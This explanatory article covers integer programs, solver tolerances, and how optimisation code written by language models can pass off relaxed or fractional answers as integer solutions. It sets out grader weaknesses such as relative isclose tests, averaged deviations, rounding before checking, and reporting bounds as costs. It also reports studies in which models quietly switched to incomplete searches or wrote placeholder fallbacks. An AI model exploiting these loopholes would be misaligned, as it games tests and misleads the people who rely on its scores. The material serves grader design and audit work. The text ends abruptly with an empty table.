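# Linear-relaxation answers accepted as integer solutions when optimisation code is graded

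## Integer programs, linear relaxations and solver tolerances

An integer program is an optimisation problem in which some or all variables must be whole numbers. Such problems are common in scheduling and logistics, since a hospital cannot roster 3.4 nurses and a retailer cannot open half a warehouse. In the usual linear form, the goal is to minimise or maximise a weighted sum of the variables, and each constraint limits another weighted sum of them. If only some variables must be whole, the problem is a mixed-integer program (MIP), though the term MIP in solver manuals tends to cover both kinds.

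The linear relaxation of an integer program is the same problem without the whole-number requirement, and it is much easier to solve. Commercial software can solve linear programs with millions of variables, but no known method solves every integer program quickly. A solution to the relaxation is often not a valid solution to the integer program, though it can look like one when written out.

Researchers and companies ask language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants and coding tools, to write optimisation code. A separate program, the grader, decides whether the code passes, and the result is used for a benchmark score or as a reward during training. Code that solves the linear relaxation and reports the result as an integer solution has solved an easier problem than the one it was given. Some graders accept it anyway because of how integer programs and their solvers work.

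### The triangle

Take three vertices with an edge between each pair, and choose as few vertices as possible so that every edge has at least one chosen endpoint. This is the vertex-cover problem on a triangle. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ equal 1 for a chosen vertex and 0 otherwise:

minimise x₁ + x₂ + x₃

subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1, with each variable 0 or 1.

A vertex cover of a triangle needs more than one vertex, because a single vertex leaves the opposite edge uncovered. Any two vertices cover all three edges, so the optimum is 2. The relaxation lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1, and setting all three to ½ satisfies every constraint with a total of 1.5. No lower total is possible, because adding the three constraints gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3.

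A relaxation's optimum is always at least as good as the integer optimum, since every integer solution is also a solution of the relaxation. The difference between the two optima on a given instance is the integrality gap, which is 0.5 for the triangle. (Work on approximation algorithms often uses the same name for a ratio, here 4/3.) The gap can also be zero. Removing one edge from the triangle leaves a path whose middle vertex covers both remaining edges. The relaxation then has exactly one optimal solution, which picks that same vertex and has the same value of 1. A program that never enforced integrality would therefore report the right value and the right vertex on the path.

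Most integer solvers use branch and bound to get from the relaxation to an integer solution. The solver first solves the relaxation. If a variable that should be whole comes back fractional, the solver branches on it by splitting the problem into two parts, one where the variable is at most the next lower whole number and one where it is at least the next higher. It then solves the relaxation of each part. The solver keeps an incumbent, which is the best integer solution so far, and a bound, which is the best value any solution could still reach according to the relaxations. It discards every part whose relaxation cannot beat the incumbent. On the triangle, branching on x₁ gives one part with x₁ = 0, where the constraints force the other two variables to 1, giving an incumbent of value 2. In the part with x₁ = 1, the edge between the other two vertices still needs a total of at least 1 from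 its endpoints, so that part cannot go below 2 either. The bound then equals the incumbent's value, and the search ends.

In practice, the incumbent and bound only have to come close. HiGHS, an open-source solver, stops by default once the relative difference between them falls to 0.0001 or the absolute difference to 0.000001, according to HiGHS's *List of options*. For CPLEX, IBM's commercial solver, IBM's *absolute MIP gap tolerance* gives the same absolute figure. Manuals also call this difference the gap. It shrinks as the search goes on, whereas the integrality gap is a fixed property of the problem as written. Solvers differ in how they express the difference as a percentage. With an incumbent of 2 and a bound of 1.5, HiGHS divides the difference by the incumbent's value and gets 25%. SCIP, a solver popular in academic work, divides it by the smaller of the two numbers, as GAMS's *SCIP*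 documents, and gets 33%.

A solver may also run out of time before proving that its incumbent, the best integer solution it has found, is optimal. The solver's bound may not correspond to any integer solution.

### Why solvers accept nearly whole numbers

Most solvers compute in double-precision floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen significant digits. Solvers that use exact rational arithmetic exist, but they are slow. Double precision cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly, each operation can add round-off error, and solving an integer program takes a very large number of operations. A test for exact equality would therefore reject correct solutions, so solver developers allow a tolerance. Gurobi, which makes another commercial solver, explains in *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* that a constraint violation smaller than the tolerance does not count.

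The integrality tolerance, ε, is the largest distance from a whole number at which a value still counts as whole. The test is

|x − round(x)| ≤ ε,

where round(x) is the nearest integer. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* has floor(x + 0.5) in place of round(x). The two can pick different integers when x lies exactly halfway, but the distance comes out the same. The feasibility tolerance does the corresponding job for constraints: a solver accepts a·x ≤ b as long as a·x − b does not exceed the tolerance.

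In Gurobi both tolerances are absolute, so they don't scale with the numbers in the model. JuMP's *Tolerances and numerical issues*, a tutorial for a modelling language embedded in Julia, gives the example of the constraint 10⁻⁸x = 10⁻⁴, whose only exact solution is x = 10,000. With a feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁸, any x between 9,999 and 10,001 passes.

Solvers therefore routinely return near-integral values. *Big M and Integrality Tolerance* (2018), a blog post on integer modelling, says users often ask why their integer variable came back as 0.9999999999975. It explains that rounding error is more or less inevitable and that software designers chose to count anything close enough as an integer. The JuMP tutorial deliberately creates a case by fixing an integer variable at 1.000001. With presolve (the clean-up pass before the main solve) and one heuristic switched off, HiGHS reports an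 optimal solution with the variable at that value. At a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, it correctly reports that no solution exists.

CPLEX allows an integrality tolerance of zero, but IBM's *integrality tolerance* warns that round-off may still leave small deviations. If one exceeds 10⁻¹⁰ at that setting, CPLEX returns a special status, optimal but with infeasibilities, instead of the usual one. The blog post adds that the user may get a suboptimal answer or be told that a feasible problem is infeasible. LINDO's *Absolute Integrality* gives the same warning about false infeasibility for the LINGO modelling package. Tight tolerances also increase running time.

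Small constraint violations can still produce a large error in the answer. The JuMP tutorial includes a linear program with 8,192 variables that the solver SCS marked as solved with an objective of about 0.00004, when the correct value is 0.8479. No constraint was off by more than 0.00006, which is within SCS's default tolerance of 0.0001, but 8,086 of the variables were slightly below their lower limit of zero. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ gave an objective of 0.848. That program has no integer variables. In integer programs, large coefficients can also cause such errors by turning a tiny deviation in a yes-or-no variable into a large quantity elsewhere in the model.

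### Default settings

The table below gives the defaults and permitted ranges for four widely used solvers. The Gurobi figures are for version 13.0 and come from Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*. The CPLEX integrality figures come from IBM's entry for version 12.9. IBM's *List of CPLEX parameters*, for version 22.1.2, gives the same definition, and *CPLEX MIP Integrality*, from AIMMS, whose modelling platform connects to several solvers, gives the same default and range. The CPLEX feasibility figures come from IBM's *feasibility tolerance*, also for version 22.1.2. The figures for CBC, an open-source solver, come from AIMMS's *Integrality* and *Primal feasibility tolerance*. Other interfaces to CBC may set their own values, though GAMS, another modelling system, lists the same feasibility default.

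| Solver | Integrality tolerance, default | Permitted range | Feasibility tolerance, default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ to 0.01 |
| CPLEX | 10⁻⁵ | 0 to 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 |
| HiGHS | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ to infinity | 10⁻⁷ (linear programs) | 10⁻¹⁰ to infinity |
| CBC | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ to 0.5 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻²⁰ to 10¹² |

In SCIP, the parameter numerics/feastol sets the feasibility tolerance, and its value is best checked in the installed copy. The command "set save" in SCIP's interactive shell writes every parameter to a file, along with its permitted range and default.

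According to HiGHS's *Feasibility and optimality*, the integer solver ignores the ordinary feasibility tolerance and applies the integrality tolerance to constraints as well. A user who tightens the feasibility tolerance to 10⁻⁹ but leaves the integrality tolerance at its default therefore still gets constraints checked at 10⁻⁶.

The default tolerances differ by a factor of ten, which is enough to change a verdict. A value of 0.999995 lies 0.000005 from 1, so it counts as whole under the defaults of Gurobi and CPLEX but as fractional under those of HiGHS and CBC. The triangle's ½ lies 50,000 times the looser tolerance from the nearest integer, so ordinary round-off cannot explain it.

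At ε = 0.5 every number passes the test, because no number lies more than 0.5 from its nearest integer. CBC and CPLEX both allow a tolerance that high, and HiGHS has no upper limit. Gurobi's maximum is 0.1, which is still loose enough to count 0.9 as an integer. IBM stresses that its parameter limits how far a computed value may be from an integer and is not an amount by which CPLEX relaxes integrality. But an older CPLEX manual page, *Slightly Infeasible Integer Variables*, explains that CPLEX does not branch on a variable that lies within the tolerance. A solver that follows this rule at ε = 0.5 would not branch on any of the three variables equal to 1/2 in the triangle example, so it would return the relaxed answer as the solution even if the model declared every variable an integer.

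### Two kinds of 0.9999999

Suppose a program prints 0.9999999 for a variable that should be 0 or 1. The solver may have branched, found an incumbent and closed the gap between the incumbent and the bound, with round-off leaving the variable one ten-millionth short of 1. Or it may never have enforced integrality, and the variable happened to land near 1. This can easily happen in HiGHS, on purpose or by accident, because the solver ignores the integrality requirement if the user picks the simplex, ipm or pdlp algorithm by name, even when the model declares one.

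A variable's value does not reliably show whether it came from an integer solve or a linear relaxation. Even a value of exactly 1.0 can come from a relaxation, since the relaxation of the path problem returns only whole numbers. If a graph contains a triangle and a separate path, the relaxed solution has three whole values and three halves, so checking only the three whole values would miss the fractional ones. The data type does not help either, because JuMP returns floating-point numbers for integer variables even after an integer solve, on account of integrality tolerances.

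Evidence of how the solver reached its answer is found elsewhere, mainly in the solver's log and the code that called the solver. SCIP's log, for instance, has columns for the nodes processed, the number of fractional variables in the current solution, the primal bound (the incumbent's value), the dual bound and the gap between them. A plain linear solve has no incumbent to report. Solvers can finish easy integer programs before any branching, so a node count of zero does not mean that the solver ignored the integer constraints. The JuMP tutorial prints a summary of such a solve, with a binary variable in the model, a relative gap of zero and a node count of zero.

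### What a grader may see

How much of this a grader can use depends on what the submission hands over.

Sometimes the grader receives only a single objective value. On the triangle, a value of 1.5 reveals the relaxation to a grader that checks for fractions, because a count of vertices must be a whole number. On the path, the relaxed program reports the correct value, 1, so the grader cannot tell from it whether the program required integer variables. Many real objectives are costs or distances that can be fractional even when the variables are integers, so a fractional total does not show whether the program solved the relaxation.

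Other graders receive the vector of variables, so they can test each entry for integrality, check the constraints and recompute the objective. The vector (½, ½, ½) fails the integrality test at any of the default tolerances in the table. A vector that passes all of these checks is a feasible solution, but it may not be optimal. For example, all three vertices of the triangle form a valid cover, but two are enough. Gurobi acknowledges that there is no simple way to check that the result of an integer solve is optimal, and it offers no mathematical proof that its own answers are.

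The program itself provides the most evidence. A grader with the source code can check whether the variables are declared as integers and which solver options the code sets. It can also rerun the code on an instance it chooses and keep the log, though rerunning takes more computing time and a safe place to run someone else's code.

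## How generated code comes to report a relaxed solution

Code can report a relaxed solution because of how it declares the variables, calls the solver, or handles the result. The snippets below are invented examples, not model output, written in Python-like code with a made-up solver interface. Several use the triangle vertex-cover problem, whose optimum is 2 and whose relaxation gives 1.5. Evidence from real generated programs follows them.

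### Continuous variables between 0 and 1

```
m = Model()
x = [m.add_var(lb=0, ub=1) for v in range(3)]   # 1 if vertex v is chosen
for u, v in [(0, 1), (1, 2), (0, 2)]:
    m.add_constraint(x[u] + x[v] >= 1)
m.minimise(sum(x))
m.solve()
print(m.status, m.objective, [v.value for v in x])
```

This prints `optimal 1.5 [0.5, 0.5, 0.5]`.

Nothing in the code requires whole numbers, although the bounds fit a yes-or-no variable and the comment describes one. In this interface a variable is continuous unless the call gives a type, so the mistake is one missing argument. The status "optimal" is accurate because the solver found the optimum of the problem it received.

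The source code shows that the variable type is missing, and the solver log lists no integer variables. The output contains halves here, but it would look normal if one edge were removed from the triangle.

### Integer variables with a relaxed solve

Now suppose the code declares the variables correctly and changes the call to the solver:

```
x = [m.add_var(type=BINARY) for v in range(3)]
# constraints and objective as before
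m.solve(relax=True)
print(m.status, "total =", m.objective)
```

This prints `optimal total = 1.5`.

Someone who finds BINARY in the source may stop looking, but a setting in a helper function or a settings file can override it. That setting doesn't have to contain the word "relax". The choice of algorithm in HiGHS or a very loose integrality tolerance can have the same effect. The log is more reliable than the declarations because it will show no incumbent, even if the model summary still lists three binary variables.

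A whole-number total doesn't show that the variables are whole numbers either. For four vertices with an edge between every pair, the relaxation again sets each variable to ½, so the program prints `optimal total = 2`. That is a believable number of vertices, but the smallest cover has three.

### A linear-programming routine

Some routines take only a table of coefficients and give no way to specify variable types. Suppose the task is to pack five items of size 4 into as few bins of capacity 10 as possible. Each bin holds at most two items, so the answer is three bins.

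```
# two items per bin, five items in total
res = solve_lp(cost=[1], rows=[[2]], at_least=[5], bounds=[(0, None)])
print("bins:", res.x[0])
print("bins, rounded up:", math.ceil(res.x[0]))
```

This prints:

```
bins: 2.5
bins, rounded up: 3
```

The second line is correct, although the program never put an item in a bin. Rounding up doesn't always give the right answer. In the four-vertex example, the relaxed total is already a whole number but is still too low. The evidence in the source code that the program solved a relaxation is the name of the routine, which a wrapper function can hide. The log, if there is one, describes a linear program. The output gives the number of bins but not which items go in each.

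Many good integer methods call a linear-programming routine, so such a call is not an error in itself. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 tasks from the operations-research literature, includes a bin-packing program by GPT-5.6-Sol that uses one. The program alternates between a linear program over possible packing patterns and an integer problem that proposes new patterns. It then solves an integer program over the patterns it has collected. On one instance it reached the reference value of 53 bins in 6.58 seconds, while the benchmark's own Gurobi program took 161.55 seconds. Without the final integer program, it could have reported a fractional number of bins for each pattern.

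### Bounds and fallbacks after a time limit

When a solver runs out of time, its interface may have similar names for the incumbent's cost and the bound, and the code can read the wrong one:

```
m.solve(time_limit=60)
print("cost:", m.best_bound)
```

Suppose the log of a minimisation problem ends with an incumbent of 104, a bound of 97 and a gap of 6.7%, and the program prints `cost: 97`. The program has reported the bound, but the solver has found no solution with that value. Because the bound is never higher than the incumbent in a minimisation problem, this mistake never makes a result look worse than it is.

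The source code shows which value the program read, and the log contains both values. If the program also returns the variables, they will usually be those of the incumbent, so anyone who recomputes the cost from them gets 104 and sees the mismatch. If it returns only the number, the error can't be detected from the output alone.

On hard instances the difference can be large. FrontierOR gave its Gurobi reference programs an hour for each large instance, and 471 of the 900 runs ended with an incumbent that Gurobi had not proved optimal. The median gap among them was 24.3%. For a minimisation task, FrontierOR scores a program's objective f against the reference value f_ref as

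(f − f_ref) / |f_ref|,

and it counts any result up to 0.01 as good enough. A program that reported the bound from a median run of this kind would score about −0.24, so it would seem to beat the reference by almost a quarter. It would not get the credit, because FrontierOR's checker also tests whether the reported objective agrees with the returned solution.

If the solver has found no incumbent at all, the code may fall back on the relaxation:

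```
m.solve(time_limit=60)
if m.solution_count == 0:
    m = m.relaxed_copy()
    m.solve()
print(m.status, m.objective)
```

On a small test instance, the solver finds an incumbent at once and the fallback never runs. On a large one, the program might print `optimal 812.4` because the second solve's status has overwritten the first's, which would have reported a timeout. The log shows both solves, but if a grader keeps only the last few lines, the run will appear successful. The fallback is easy to find in the source code, but testing exposes it only when an instance is hard enough to trigger it.

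### Penalty and first-order methods

A program can also do without an integer solver and move step by step in the direction that lowers the cost. Methods that use only slopes in this way are called first-order methods. They often handle a constraint by adding a penalty for violating it. Take a yes-or-no variable z that costs 3, with a constraint z ≥ 1 that forces it to be 1:

```
z, weight = 0.5, 10_000
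for step in range(1000):
    slope = 3 - weight * (1 - z)
    z = z - slope / (2 * weight)
print(f"z = {z:.4f}, cost = {3 * z:.4f}")
```

This prints `z = 0.9997, cost = 2.9991`.

The loop minimises 3z + (weight/2)(1 − z)², which is the cost plus the penalty. The slope is zero where

z = 1 − 3/weight = 0.9997.

More steps would therefore not bring z any closer to 1. A larger penalty weight would, but z would still fall slightly short. Stopping early adds a further error, and after ten steps z is only 0.9992.

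The value 0.9997 is 30 times as far from 1 as the default tolerances of Gurobi and CPLEX allow. Rounding it gives the right answer here, but only because the relaxed problem has a whole-number solution. On the triangle, the same method would give all three variables values just below ½, since nothing in it requires whole numbers. The source code contains a penalty weight and a stopping rule but no branching step, and there may be no solver log. The output has values near whole numbers and a cost slightly below that of any valid solution.

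### Fractions printed as whole numbers

The last step is printing, and it can hide the result of any of the earlier mistakes:

```
x, total = [0.5, 0.5, 0.5], 1.5
print("chosen:", [f"{v:.0f}" for v in x], "total:", f"{total:.0f}")
```

This prints `chosen: ['0', '0', '0'] total: 2`.

When Python formats numbers with no decimal places, it rounds exact halves to the nearest even integer. For the triangle, the total of 1.5 prints as 2, which is the correct optimum, but each vertex's value of 0.5 prints as 0, so the printed cover is empty. A grader that checks only the total will accept this answer. Even with three decimal places, the penalty method's 0.9997 prints as 1.000.

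A threshold can do the same job as a format string. FrontierOR reproduces part of a program by DeepSeek-R1 that treats a yes-or-no variable as 1 if its value is above 0.5. After an integer solve this is a sensible way to deal with values such as 0.9999999. After a relaxed solve it turns every fraction into a yes or a no, and on the triangle it would choose no vertices at all. (The DeepSeek-R1 program failed for another reason: it invented identification numbers for links that were not in the network.)

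The format string or threshold is visible in the source code, and the solver's log still has the objective of 1.5. But a grader that receives only the printed output cannot recover the original values.

### Wrong variable types in generated code

Researchers have found several of these errors in code from language models. A search limited to preprints found no measurement of how often such code reports relaxed answers as integer ones. The available figures cover either broader groups of errors or different shortcuts.

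Such errors are hard to catch during generation because the program runs normally. The usual repair method is to feed the solver's error messages back to the model. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), this helps only with the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors. The survey also cites ReLoop, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had a solver feasibility rate of 91.1% on one set of problems but formulated only 0.5% of them correctly. Those formulation errors could be of any kind, and a missing constraint, like a missing integer type, raises no error message.

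There is some direct evidence that models choose the wrong variable type. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective*, had a language model compare 100 incorrect answers from another model, the small open Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correct formulations. On average, a third of the variables, constraints and objectives in an answer were wrong. The researchers add that models often struggle to decide whether a variable should be integer or continuous, but they give no figure alongside this claim.

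The training method in the same paper gives a relaxed answer some credit. Liu and colleagues reward a model with

R = 0.2 · R_fid + 0.8 · R_acc,

where R_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and R_fid measures how close the objective value is to the correct one. A relaxed answer of 1.5 on the triangle is 0.5 away from 2, so R_fid is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75 and the total reward is 0.15. A correct answer earns 1. The purpose of the partial credit is to help models learn from near misses on difficult problems, but a relaxation with a small integrality gap is also a near miss by this measure.

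Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed classification in *OptArgus*. They call an optimisation model or program a hallucination if it looks plausible but encodes a different problem from the one described. They list 83 types of error: 18 in the objective, 18 in the variables, 31 in the constraints and 16 in the implementation. Five of these directly concern relaxed answers.

| Category in OptArgus | What goes wrong | Example |
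|---|---|---|
| 2.2.1 Relaxing a discrete variable into a continuous variable | The mathematical model allows fractions where the problem needs whole numbers | A warehouse that is 0.4 open |
| 4.2.1 Wrong API variable type | The mathematical model is right, but the code gives the variable the wrong type | 2.4 truck trips |
| 4.5.1 Wrong solution variable readout | The code reports values other than the decisions | Slack values in place of the chosen route |
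| 4.5.2 Misreported objective value | The code takes the objective from the wrong place or gives it the wrong sign | A value from presolve |
| 4.5.3 Stale result object or wrong post-processing | The code reads an old result or alters the new one | Inappropriate rounding |

Reporting a bound as the cost of a solution fits category 4.5.2, although it is not among the listed examples. No category is specific to integer models solved in relaxed mode. The closest is 4.4.2, incompatible solver selection, which covers code that solves a different relaxation without warning.

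Li and colleagues built three sets of test cases. The first contains 484 correct cases from five existing benchmarks. Six operations-research experts checked the problem description, mathematical model and code of each. For the second set, the researchers planted a single error in a copy of a correct case, aiming for up to 30 cases per error type. The resulting 1,266 cases cover 58 of the 83 types, including 355 variable errors and 383 implementation errors. Relaxed discrete variables were among the types common enough to sample from all the source benchmarks. Because the researchers planted these errors, their number doesn't measure how often models make them.

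The third set does contain models' own mistakes. Thirteen models each attempted all 484 problems, and experts labelled the resulting 6,292 answers. They found variable errors in 1,126 (18%) and implementation errors in 675 (11%); an answer could have both. The share with variable errors ranged from 9.5% for Kimi-K2.5 to 39.3% for Qwen3-32b. Of the implementation errors, 397 came from one small model, Qwen3-4b.

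The experts labelled only the four broad groups in this set, because finer labels would have cost more and been less reliable. The 1,126 variable errors therefore also include missing indices, wrong bounds and continuous variables wrongly restricted to integers. That total is an upper limit on how often these models relaxed a variable in the mathematical model, and the real number could be far lower. Li and colleagues planned to release their data only once the paper was accepted, so outsiders could not yet count the relaxed variables. The researchers also left out stronger models such as GPT-5.4, which would have made too few mistakes on these fairly easy problems to be worth labelling.

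Across the thirteen models, 4,788 of the same answers had the correct objective value, but the experts still found an error in 580 of them, or 12%. The rate ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a model specially trained for optimisation. Again, it is unknown how many of these errors involved relaxed variables.

Li and colleagues' detector, also called OptArgus, is a group of language-model agents that compare the description, the mathematical model and the code. It reported no error in 85% of the correct cases. In cases with a planted error, its first guess was the exact type 40% of the time. On mistakes that language models had made themselves, its F1 score for variable errors was 0.495, compared with 0.328 for a single agent given the same information. An F1 score of 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. The detector can help a human auditor, but it would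 miss too many errors to serve as a grader.

FrontierOR tests newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on much larger problems. Its checker tests whether each variable takes a permitted value, so it should reject a fractional answer to a yes-or-no decision. The share of large instances with a valid solution ranged from 9% to 69% across twelve models. The benchmark sorts failed programs into five groups: flaws in the formulation, wrong constraints, wrong output format, failed heuristic searches and programming errors. A relaxed variable could fall into more than one of these groups, so readers can't count the relaxed variables from the published breakdown.

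### Shortcuts in generated combinatorial solvers

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often generated programs take a related shortcut, replacing a complete search, which is guaranteed to find the best solution given enough time, with a faster search that has no such guarantee. They tested GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 combinatorial problems with 4,577 instances. For each problem, the models wrote a solver in plain Python, in Python with Google's OR-Tools solver, and in the modelling language MiniZinc with OR-Tools as its solver. One prompt asked only for a correct program, and a second also asked for an efficient one. The models had up to four rounds to repair each program, which then had 256 seconds per instance.

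The researchers compared the programs from the two prompts using a detector that looks for patterns in the source code. In plain Python, 16.2% of the programs written for efficiency contained an undisclosed switch to an incomplete search. The rate was 11.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14.1% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 23.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The true rates are probably higher, since the detector was designed to avoid false alarms even if it missed some cases.

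With the switch, the average share of correct answers on the affected problems rose by 5.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.8 for GPT-5.3-Codex, but fell by 3.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A faster search can finish where a complete one runs out of time. In the worst case, an arrangement puzzle called the anti-magic square, GPT-5.3-Codex's share of correct answers fell from 82.6% to 8.7%. It had dropped an exhaustive search that its other version used for small instances, and had steered the remaining random search towards cells that looked wrong.

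These programs did not report relaxed solutions, because even an incomplete search returns whole numbers. The study was also unlikely to find any, since the plain Python programs could use only the standard library, which has no linear-programming routine, and the OR-Tools solver in the other two settings works only with integer variables. Finding no relaxed solutions here is therefore not evidence that models avoid them elsewhere.

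Wang and colleagues did find mistakes similar to the time-limit ones. In a bus-driver scheduling problem, the input included a lower bound on the number of shifts. GPT-5.3-Codex treated that bound as the known optimum, fixed the number of shifts to it and removed the objective. On most instances the bound was too low, so the altered problem had no solution and the program failed. A program that printed the bound would have produced a number, which a grader might have accepted. The detector found this kind of substitution in only two of GPT-5.3-Codex's 98 MiniZinc programs and in none from the other two models.

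Fallback answers were more common. For a problem about packing squares without overlap, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program whose fallback for large instances placed every square in the same corner. The output had the right format, but the checker rejected it. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a similar fallback for a chess puzzle, with a comment that it would "hope for the best". On five problems that the researchers single out, such fallbacks accounted for about 330 wrong answers across the three models. Models also often added their own time limits, which the researchers had to forbid in the prompt to keep the comparison fair. A grader that sets no time limit can therefore still receive the result of a search that stopped early.

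## Integrality tests that let fractional values through

A grader that receives the variables can apply the solvers' own integrality test, |x − round(x)| ≤ ε. It may instead use a library function for comparing decimals, or an average over all the variables, and some of these alternatives accept clearly fractional values. Even the solvers' test can accept a wrong answer if the model multiplies a tiny deviation from an integer by a large number.

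### Relative tests

A relative test allows a larger error for larger numbers. This makes sense for most computed quantities, since an error of 1 matters in a total of 10 but hardly in a total of a billion. Python's main numerical library, NumPy, has a function of this kind called isclose, and a grader can test a whole vector with one line:

```
whole = np.isclose(x, np.round(x))
```

With the default settings, isclose(a, b) is true if

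|a − b| ≤ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵·|b|.

Suppose x is 60,000.5, which NumPy rounds to 60,000. The difference is 0.5 and the formula allows up to 0.60000001, so 60,000.5 passes as a whole number.

The test stops working altogether once the allowance reaches 0.5, which happens at

|b| = (0.5 − 10⁻⁸) / 10⁻⁵ = 49,999.999.

The test allows an error of only 0.00001 at a value of 1, but about 0.01 at 1,000 and 0.1 at 10,000. From 50,000 upwards, every fraction passes. A grader that works well on yes-or-no decisions can therefore accept fractional quantities in a production plan that runs to tens of thousands of units.

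An error of half a unit in 60,000 often makes little difference to the objective, but it can decide whether a problem has a solution at all. Suppose a factory packs bottles two to a box and must pack exactly 120,001 of them, so the number of boxes x must satisfy 2x = 120,001. This has no integer solution, but the relaxation gives x = 60,000.5, which satisfies the constraint exactly and passes isclose, so the grader accepts it.

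NumPy's documentation has a warning that the defaults don't suit numbers much smaller than one, but none about large numbers. In one of its examples, 10,000,000,000 and 10,000,100,000 count as close, although they are 100,000 apart.

The defaults also cause trouble at zero, where the allowance is only 10⁻⁸. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ may return 0.999995 for one yes-or-no variable and 0.000005 for another. The two values are equally far from a whole number, but isclose accepts the first and rejects the second.

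A purely relative test is worse at zero. Python's built-in math.isclose(a, b) is true if

|a − b| ≤ max(rel_tol · max(|a|, |b|), abs_tol),

where rel_tol is 10⁻⁹ and abs_tol is 0 by default. To compare 10⁻¹² with 0, it allows an error of 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻²¹, so it rejects 10⁻¹² as a zero. Barker (2015), in *PEP 485*, the proposal that added this function to Python, explains that "no value is small relative to zero". In a problem where most decisions are "no", a trace of round-off in any one of them would make a correct solution fail.

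Barker chose this default deliberately. He argues that a non-zero default could let bad tests pass unnoticed, whereas with a default of zero, a comparison with zero fails at once and prompts the programmer to choose a suitable value. His argument depends on somebody seeing the failure, but in automated training a wrongly rejected solution may simply earn no reward. The default also doesn't fix the test for large numbers, because math.isclose treats every fractional value above 500 million as equal to the nearest integer.

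An absolute test avoids both problems because consecutive whole numbers are always 1 apart, however large they are. Round-off grows with size, but slowly. Near 60,000, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 7 × 10⁻¹² apart, far less than a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. Precision becomes a problem only at much larger values. Gurobi points out that a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on a variable of size 10¹⁰ requires a relative accuracy of 10⁻¹⁶, which is finer than double precision can represent.

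An absolute test still needs a sensible tolerance. The assertAlmostEqual function in Python's unit-testing library rounds the difference between two numbers to seven decimal places and compares the result with zero. Used as an integrality test, it allows an error of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. This is stricter than the default tolerance of any of the four solvers in the earlier table, so the test would reject many valid integer solutions.

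A test that copies the solver's own tolerance can also be slightly too strict. In the Gurobi support thread *How to interpret IntFeasTol?*, a user set the integrality tolerance to 10⁻⁶ and received a solution that violated integrality by about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. A Gurobi employee explained that the solver works on the simplified model that presolve produces, and that translating the solution back to the original model can push some variables past the tolerance.

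### Averages over the variables

Some graders might combine all the deviations into one figure:

```
error = np.mean(np.abs(x - np.round(x)))
whole = error <= 0.001
```

If a vector has 999 whole values and a single 0.5, its mean deviation from the nearest integer is 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005, so it passes any threshold above 0.0005. A tighter threshold only increases the number of variables needed for the 0.5 to pass. At 10⁻⁵, it passes once there are 50,000 variables. Accepting a solution because 99% of its variables are whole has the same flaw.

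Relaxations often produce vectors in which nearly all the values are whole. Suppose there are 1,000 items of different value, each weighing 2 kg, and a container that holds 1,001 kg. The relaxation packs the 500 most valuable items and half of the next one, so 999 of the values are whole and one is 0.5.

This follows because the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, returns a basic solution. *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026) notes that in a problem with n variables and m constraints, at least n − m variables of a basic solution are at one of their bounds. A yes-or-no variable has bounds of 0 and 1, so its value is an integer when it is at a bound. The container problem has one constraint, so at most one of its values can be fractional. With ten constraints, up to ten could be fractional, and the mean deviation would still be no more than 0.005.

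The same paper describes a related problem inside solvers that use PDHG, a first-order method for linear programs. HiGHS's pdlp option uses a version of it. The constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 prevents two yes-or-no decisions from both being "yes". A simplex solution of the relaxation satisfies such a constraint to within 10⁻⁶, but a PDHG solution can violate a substantial number of them by large amounts and still meet the method's stopping criteria. Those criteria usually combine the violations of all constraints and compare the result with the size of the numbers in the problem, so a few large violations can have little effect. A grader that averages constraint violations would miss them in much the same way.

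The remedy is to test the largest deviation, which is 0.5 in the container problem no matter how many other items there are. Gurobi's solution-quality attributes also report maximums. IntVio is the largest integrality violation, and ConstrVio is the largest constraint violation.

### Rounding before the test

An integrality test is useless if the grader has already rounded the values:

```
x = np.round(x)
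whole = np.all(np.abs(x - np.round(x)) <= 1e-5)
```

The second line is always true for ordinary numbers. The rounding is easy to see here, but in a longer program it may happen in the function that reads the submission, or when the grader stores the values in an array of integers. Python's int() causes another problem because it cuts off the decimals, turning 0.9999999, which should count as 1, into 0.

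Whether the grader rejects the fractional answer depends on which values it uses to check the constraints. For the triangle, NumPy rounds (½, ½, ½) to (0, 0, 0). If the grader checks the rounded values, it finds three uncovered edges and rejects the answer. If it checks the original values, each edge has ½ + ½ = 1, so the constraints hold. The grader then accepts a cover of value 1.5, although the smallest integer cover has value 2, because it tested the rounded vector for integrality and the original vector for the constraints, and neither vector passes both tests.

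Rounding has a proper place in checking, but the grader has to measure the deviation from whole numbers first.

NaN and infinity can also pass integrality tests. A failed calculation may leave NaN ("not a number") in the output. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a grader that rejects a variable only if its deviation is greater than ε accepts NaN. Infinity passes an isclose test because isclose treats infinity as close to itself.

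The table applies the different tests to the examples so far, taking 10⁻⁵ as the right tolerance.

| Test | 0.5 | 60,000.5 | 0.000005 | 10⁻¹² | 999 whole values and one 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
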